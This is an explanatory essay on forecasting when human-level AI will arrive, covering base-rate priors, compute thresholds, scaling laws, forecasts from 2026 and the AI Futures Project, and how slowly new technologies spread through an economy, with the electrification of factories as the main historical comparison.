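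Davidson replaced Laplace's even chance of success in the first year with a much lower one, centrally about 1 in 300, based on how often researchers achieve ambitious goals. Seventy years without success then lower the yearly chance only to about 1 in 370, and the chance in the next ten years is 2.6 percent. The wait hardly changes the estimate, which depends almost entirely on the starting assumption.

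He also changed what counts as a trial. A year in which ten thousand people work on AI should presumably count for more than one in which fifty do. In one version, a trial occurs each time total researcher-years grow by 1 percent, and in another, each time the compute used in the largest training run grows by 1 percent.

The doubling times that Sevilla and colleagues estimated illustrate the effect. At one doubling every 21.3 months, training compute doubled about 30 times between 1956 and 2010. At one every 5.7 months, it doubled about 34 more times by 2026, so more than half of the effort, measured in doublings, has come since 2010. If the pace holds, compute will double another 21 times in the next ten years. Applying Laplace's formula to doublings instead of years then gives 21/86, or 24 percent, which is twice the result from counting years.

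Combining the versions of his method, Davidson put the chance of success at about 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100, with plausible assumptions giving ranges of 1 to 18 percent and 5 to 35 percent. A reader commenting on a copy of the explainer *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* on the forum LessWrong called the method useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" was or give it a sensible probability. That goes too far, since the probability is only meant to reflect how hard the problem should have looked in 1956. But choosing it is the weakest part of the method, because the history of other research goals doesn't show whether it should be 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

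### Forecasts from a computing threshold

If computing power is the main bottleneck, a forecaster can estimate how much AI needs and when that much will be affordable. Hans Moravec did this in 1998, starting with the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He knew from robotics that detecting edges and motion as well as a retina does takes roughly a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion instructions a second, which he expected cheap computers to reach in the 2020s.

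Moravec's hardware forecast was very good. A gaming graphics card from the early 2020s does roughly as many simple operations a second as he predicted. But such a card was not enough to produce human-level AI, because he had estimated the computing needed to run a brain, not the much larger amount needed to train one.

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, also then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Longterm Wiki's *Biological Anchors* describes the report as one of the most cited attempts of its kind. A low estimate is the computation a person's brain does while growing up, which is about 10^24 operations if a brain does about 10^15 a second. A high estimate is the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10^41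 operations. Cotra spread her probability across these and several estimates in between, added forecasts of hardware prices and spending, and got a median arrival date of around 2050. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040.

Training runs passed 10^24 operations in about 2022 without producing transformative AI, so the lowest threshold was too low for the methods of the time. Cotra seems to have made a larger error in the other direction, by expecting better methods to halve the compute needed for a given result only every two or three years. Later estimates of this progress are much higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the gain at about 3.5-fold a year.

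Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured a slower rate by experiment. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years.

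| Estimate of efficiency gains | Per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption in 2020 (halving every 2.5 years) | 1.3-fold | 16-fold |
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9-fold | about 550-fold |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | about 280,000-fold |

Small experiments probably understate the gain, because some methods help only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a made-up example of a method that saves about 10 percent in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Even so, the estimates differ so widely that a forecaster who knew the threshold exactly could still be off by decades.

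### Scaling laws and Wright's law

Developers can measure progress more directly with the loss, or log-perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. After the words "I really like", the model assigns some probability to the word that actually follows, such as "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many words. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

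For training compute, a scaling law can be written as:

*L* = *E* + (*C*₀/*C*)^*a*

Here *C* is training compute, *C*₀ and *a* are constants, and *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. This curve has the same form as Wright's law, with compute in place of cumulative production, but the improvement is much slower. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found an exponent of about 0.05, with *E* too small to matter in the range they studied, so each doubling of compute cut the loss by about 3 percent. The cost of solar panels falls by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, while cutting the loss by 20 percent would take about 87 times as much compute.

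A scaling law is better established than Wright's law in one respect, because researchers can test it by experiment. They can train models with the same method but different amounts of compute, which shows directly that more compute lowers the loss.

A solar forecaster knows which price matters, because buyers compare it with the price of power from gas or coal, but nobody knew in advance how low a model's loss had to be for it to do original mathematics. When OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The losses in the table below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026),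 and the last column converts them back into probabilities.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose by only seven percentage points between GPT-4 and a model that could do groundbreaking mathematics. A forecaster who had predicted the loss perfectly would still have had to guess what a model with that loss could do.

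Loss also leaves out what developers add after this first stage of training, known as pretraining. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practice tasks and learn from the results (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

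### Forecasts that expected too little

In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, an OpenAI model solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

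The survey and the count of other solved problems come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which scores 18 months of forecasts. Todd, who had argued that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, had put the chance of a Millennium solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. Laplace's rule, applied in December 2024, would have put the chance of one within two years at about 3 percent. A single surprise does not refute a 3 percent forecast, but Todd found similar errors on other questions. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems with known answers, he expected models to reach 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. They reached 94 percent by September 2026.

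Superforecasters, who have outstanding records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Todd gives two reasons for his own missed forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would fall partway back to the older trend. He also misread low scores. If a model's score doubles from 2 to 4 percent in one period, the same pace would later take it from 10 to 20 percent in the same amount of time, not from 10 to 12. Energy experts made a similar mistake about solar power when they gave too little weight to the past trend.

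Many of these questions concern tests whose answers a computer can check, and AI developers train their models on such tasks. The forecasts also cover a single period, so their errors are not independent. In the 1972 poll of computer scientists, those who expected human-level AI within 20 years were much too early, so the direction of error can change.

### The acceleration of 2026

OpenAI's figures show the loss falling much faster in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to 13 models and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and one year at the later rate. Under a scaling law, steadily growing compute would make the loss fall more slowly over time, so OpenAI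 must have increased compute faster, found better methods or both.

Other measures sped up earlier. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons* reports that it used to double every 7 months and has doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024, so it now grows about 10-fold a year instead of about 3-fold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

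METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI assistance, changed several forecasts within weeks. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Before METR's finding, even the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50 percent. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is a higher bar than human-level AI.

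They reached these dates in several ways:

| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, limited to runs that match METR's estimates for November | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growing speedup from AI relative to a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
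| Extending the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on many of the same recent data, much of it from one company. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the full model gave less than a 4 percent chance to an AI-driven speedup as large as the one METR's estimates imply for November. The group kept only the few simulated futures that matched, but this still relies on a model that has just failed an important test. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge the problem and list possible causes, but have not settled on one.

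Lifland and Kokotajlo still have one of the best forecasting records. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and they later raised the estimate to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the scenario's rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029.

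The forecast dates have moved a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between January and April 2026. The August update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), changed the forecasts little, but the November update changed them a great deal. The next revision will probably be large too, and it could go in either direction.

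### Reasons to doubt the short dates

One good skeptical argument is that the acceleration is real but has a different cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which use large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited AI assistants with that speedup, because they were not good enough then. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. If that was the same change arriving later, each company has had a single jump followed by steady progress, and there is no sign yet of AI speeding up its own development.

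METR partly agrees. According to Lorica, METR thinks other causes probably mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025, and attributes most of the speedup to AI only in the most recent period. It also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. But METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot decide between these accounts. More data should settle the question. If AI assistance is the cause, Anthropic's progress should keep accelerating through 2027, whereas if the cause is a late switch to reasoning models, progress should follow a straight line.

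OpenAI's loss may have dropped for an equally ordinary reason. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This fits the record fairly well, since Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2's loss was hardly better than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older. If the model with a loss of 0.76 dates from about September 2026, loss has fallen by an average of about 0.04 a year since GPT-4, which is twice the slow rate but less than a third of the fast one. If gw is right, the fast rate should not last, because OpenAI can apply the accumulated research only once.

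Part of the break could also come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so this could have hidden some of the progress before 2026, but it cannot explain a fall that began two years after the change. Broader indexes of capability show no matching break in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have hypothesized that models differ in how well they use extra output.

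Progress is also uneven across tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived. The exception was WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to write working code for an unusual problem, with no outside tools. This may be because developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. That explanation would support the skeptics, because much of the economy's work is closer to an unusual problem with few attempts than to a mathematical proof that a computer can check.

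Compute could become a bottleneck again, because companies cannot keep multiplying their spending forever. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* argues that if training compute grows half as fast, the time horizon will too. The horizon would then double every 7 months, as it once did, instead of every 3.5, and a tenfold gain would take about two years instead of one. AI might make up the difference by helping to invent better methods, though models fell well short when Epoch AI tested whether they could invent one.

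Some forecasters accept most of the evidence and still think the dates are too early. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent (Mowshowitz 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). He worries that people who ignored the signs for months are now overreacting to one report. Still, he would be surprised if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

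### How far the evidence should move the estimate

A forecaster can use the odds form of Bayes' rule to combine current evidence with the long wait. This requires estimating how much more likely the progress of 2026 would be if human-level AI were less than ten years away than if it were further off. The table uses illustrative factors of 10 and 50.

| Starting chance of human-level AI in the next ten years | If the evidence is 10 times as likely | If it is 50 times as likely |
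|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (1 in 300 in the first year) | 21% | 58% |
| 3.6% (two hypotheses, even odds, 70 empty years) | 27% | 65% |
| 12% (Laplace's rule) | 58% | 88% |

The starting point still matters a good deal with a factor of 10, but with a factor of 50, even the most pessimistic of the three forecasters should think human-level AI is more likely than not by 2036.

Chess is a reason to be careful about using a large factor. Many people once thought that playing it well required general intelligence, but an IBM computer beat the world champion in 1997, and human-level AI did not follow within ten years. That computer could do almost nothing else, though, while a single model in 2026 can write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions. That breadth makes a factor of at least 10 reasonable, which makes the seventy years without human-level AI much weaker evidence about the next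 ten years than the last two years are. An AI system that invented an important new training method by itself would add much more evidence than another famous proof, which would add little because AI is already good at proofs.

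## How fast AI spreads after the breakthrough

The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are about what a laboratory can build. Companies would then have to work out how to use it, and forecasters disagree by decades about how long that would take. Forecasters already have some evidence, because today's AI can do parts of many jobs and surveys record who uses it and what has changed.

### Brooks's four time scales

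In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks argues that people make bad predictions because they mix up four processes that run at very different speeds. Research takes a decade or two, often longer. Hype spreads in months. For example, San Francisco's buses carried no ads for AI agents in mid-2025, but a year later nearly all their AI ads were for agents. Deployment, the step from a well-engineered product to mass adoption, usually takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware. Reshaping an economy takes over 50 years of continuous use at scale.

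Software costs nothing to copy, but it can still spread slowly because some companies wait to see how a new program works for others, and some do not want to change how they operate. Brooks's example is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began developing in 1969, and Linux, a free version that appeared in 1991. Every computer science graduate student had heard of Linux within five years, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. His hardware example is self-driving cars. In 1987 he heard a talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. In 2026 the American market leader, Waymo, has a license for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars. One of them had recently failed to take Brooks to his house, even after he spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer service.

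Brooks picked these examples, and some technologies have moved faster. White LEDs took over nearly half of American lighting in the 2010s, though only after fourteen years on the market. When a reader suggested that the cycles are getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had made the same mistake about every technology he discussed. That is a good reason to doubt the suggestion, but it does not show whether the causes of past delays apply to AI. His figures imply mass adoption of AI in the 2040s and a reshaped economy after 2070, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022.

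### Why factories took decades to benefit from electric motors

The best-known explanation of slow diffusion comes from American factories. In the 1980s, economists were puzzled that computers had spread so widely but done so little for productivity, or output per hour worked. *Computer and Dynamo* (David, 1989) compared the computer with the electric generator and argued for judging both over a long period.

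In a nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and how one breakdown could stop the whole factory. Machines also had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order the work required.

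Factories probably began using electric motors in 1883, but at first a motor only replaced the steam engine, and factories kept the shafts and belts that drove the machines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Engineers later gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft (group drive), and finally gave each machine its own motor (unit drive).

Unit drive made redesigning factories worthwhile. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that owners could place machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through faster. Buildings no longer had to support heavy shafts, so they could be lighter and have a single story. Managers could also rearrange one department without shutting down the others. But few owners would replace a factory that still worked, and many waited until the 1920s,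 when conditions favored investment in new plants.

| Year | Share of factory machinery power from electric motors | Output per hour of labor (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

The first share, for about 1900, comes from a later article by David, which *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* discusses. The other two shares are from David and Wright, and the productivity figures are from Devine.

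Electric motors grew from a very small share of factory power in 1899 to half in 1919, while output per hour grew by only about 1.2 percent a year. Over the next decade, output per hour grew by 72 percent, or about 5.6 percent a year. Someone who looked only at productivity in 1919 would have concluded that electricity hardly mattered, even though factories were adopting it rapidly.

Electricity was only part of the reason productivity surged in the 1920s. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, partly because large regional utilities had escaped regulation by individual towns. The end of mass immigration from Europe also raised wages, which by the early 1920s were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, giving employers more reason to use labor efficiently. David and Wright think the surge came from the combination of these changes. The evidence is mostly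 about whole industries because, as *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) points out, the census records of individual factories no longer exist.

The case supports Brooks's explanation of the delay better than his figure of fifty years. The productivity surge began about 36 years after the first factory motor, and only about 20 years after motors reached 5 percent of factory power.

### AI as normal technology

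In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor apply this kind of history to AI. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

*AI as Normal Technology* divides AI's development and spread into four stages, which Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate with software. Researchers develop a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters then learn to use it, perhaps by making simple apps for themselves. Finally, organizations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model mostly speeds up the first.

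Rules and institutions can delay the last stage of adoption for a very long time. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. Reliability matters most where mistakes do serious harm. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used program meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found that it missed about two thirds of cases. Doctors can also be sued for their errors. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to about 12 percent in 2024.

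Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that AI often speeds up steps that were not causing the delay. If a company takes two weeks to write an application and a regulator takes a year to approve it, writing it in an hour saves less than 4 percent of the total time. In law and some sciences, competitors may also use AI against one another, so that everyone produces more documents and nobody is better off.

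The two of them expect slow effects even if AI keeps improving rapidly, and say that a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view. That is consistent, but it means that the theory has to be tested with evidence from the economy rather than news about AI models. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

### Ten steps to transformative AI by 2043

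In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) set a higher bar than most forecasts of human-level AI. They call AI "transformative" only once it is used on a large scale and can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They list ten things that would have to happen first and estimate the chance of each, assuming the ones it depends on have happened.

| Step | Estimated chance |
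|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn skills faster than people do | 40% |
| AI costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
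| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base some of their estimates on historical precedent. They assume a severe depression about once every 200 years, which gives a 10 percent chance of one in 20 years, and guess that half of such depressions would delay AI past 2043. They also estimate that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and that hardware would improve at most 100-fold in fifteen years if long-run trends continued.

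They admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer. Progress since 2023 bears mainly on the first three steps, but treating all three as certain raises the total only to about 10 percent. The steps for robots and factories then matter most. A reader who thinks cheap human-level AI would be good at designing both could raise each step to 90 percent, which would bring the total to 31 percent. The 0.4 percent estimate is sensitive to these assumptions, but they are right that a working system is only the start of a transformed economy.

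### Why AI could spread faster than electricity

AI runs on devices that people already own. Edison had to build power stations before he could sell electricity, whereas anyone with a phone can try a new chatbot on the day it is released. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but they distinguish deployment, which makes a product available, from diffusion, which requires people to use it and change how they work. They think instant deployment probably speeds up diffusion only slightly. It feels much faster because people now have to decide about each new use of AI as soon as they hear of it.

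AI services also improve after a company adopts them. A motor installed in 1905 was no better in 1915, but a company that subscribed to a chatbot in 2023 now has a far more capable one without replacing any equipment. Developers can also remove some obstacles for all users at once. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on a given day. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites this as evidence of slow diffusion. But it also reports that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so the obstacle in this case was just having to pick the model from a menu.

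The most important difference is that AI can do some of the work of its own adoption. Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues (2024) note in *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* that AI can increasingly operate other software and so connect systems a company already has. An AI agent that writes programs could link itself to an old accounting system, a job that once required programmers. Ben-Ishai and colleagues all worked for Google or its parent company and were optimistic about AI, but they wrote that a new technology needs decades of further inventions, policy choices and sustained effort. OpenAI has also had to send its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. AI may take over more of that work, but it cannot change a law or make a hospital accept legal responsibility.

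Some critics object to comparing AI with electricity. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that when machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that used their brains, and asks what they would move to if machines replaced that too. This is a good reason to expect AI to have larger effects than electricity had, but it is little help in predicting how soon they will come.

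### Who uses AI, and how much

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these were curious early adopters, and that the total had apparently only doubled a year later. Growth has continued since, and more than a billion people now use AI. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. That is a lot for an industry that had hardly any customers four years earlier, but it is less than 0.1 percent of world output.

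The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, so later figures are not comparable with earlier ones. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Among companies with at least 250 employees, it averaged 40.7 percent over recent surveys (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

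The share of companies using AI rose seven percentage points in eleven months, about three times as fast as the average rise in electric motors' share of factory power between 1900 and 1919. But the motor figure measures how much of factories' power was electric, while the AI figure includes any company where even one employee asks a chatbot one question.

Time spent using AI is a better measure, and it is still low. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 percent of their firms used AI, far more than in the census figures, probably in part because so many businesses in the census are tiny. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but the average was only 1.5 hours a week.

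### Productivity and jobs

Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

The census answers on jobs are similar. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3 percent of businesses said AI had increased their total employment in the previous six months, 2.0 percent said it had reduced it, and 95.7 percent reported no change. Two years earlier, 5.4 percent had reported an increase or decrease, although only about 5 percent were using AI. Some may have tried AI and stopped, but the mismatch suggests that many of the answers are noise. The survey also cannot detect jobs that companies would have created without AI, and it ended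 before the fast progress of 2026.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that US output per hour rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), then revised this to 2.4 percent on December 8 (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). The yearly rate was 2.8 percent in the first quarter (Quartz, 2026), so it has not been rising steadily.

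| Period | US productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Growth is faster than in the 2010s but close to the long-run average. The improvement since 2019 includes several years before businesses used much AI. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Companies replacing workers with AI would cause a fall like that, but so would profits rising for other reasons.

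Any effect on productivity so far should be small. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's figures, quoted in the rebuttal *AI is Not Normal Technology*. If people worked 25 percent faster in those hours, the economy would become 0.1 to 0.9 percent more productive. Spread over two years, an effect that small is hard to detect in statistics that the bureau revised by 0.3 points in a month. The figures so far rule out a rapid transformation of the economy by 2026, but they are consistent with both slow diffusion and the early part of fast diffusion.

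### What to watch over the next few years

Hours of AI use would be more informative than the number of companies using it. Growth in the number of companies would not support either side, since electric motors were already common in 1919, before they did much for productivity. But if executives and their employees went from using AI an hour or two a week to using it for most of the working day by 2028, companies would almost certainly have begun to redesign their work.

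New companies may do this first, as new factories did in the 1920s, because they have no old arrangements to protect. Yotzov and colleagues already find more AI use at younger firms. The case for fast diffusion would be stronger if those firms took large markets from older rivals within a few years. If older firms kept their markets and only added chatbots to existing jobs, AI would be at the same stage as the electric motor in the Taftville mill.

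Productivity growth would have to be both high and widespread. During the computer boom from the mid-1990s to the early 2000s, it was about 3 percent a year. Several years of growth well above that would be hard to reconcile with Brooks's fifty years, while growth near 2 percent through 2030 would support him. David and Wright use a distinction from the economist Arnold Harberger, who compared growth across all industries to yeast and growth in a few places to mushrooms. Growth in the 1920s was like yeast, with productivity speeding up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries. American manufacturing productivity fell 0.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so AI has not yet had a comparable effect.

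The clearest test would come if a superhuman AI researcher exists in 2027, as the AI Futures Project predicts. If productivity growth were still near 2 percent three years later, that would be strong evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor, who predict slow effects even from very capable AI. If AI research stalled instead, slow growth would do little to show which side is right, because both would expect it.
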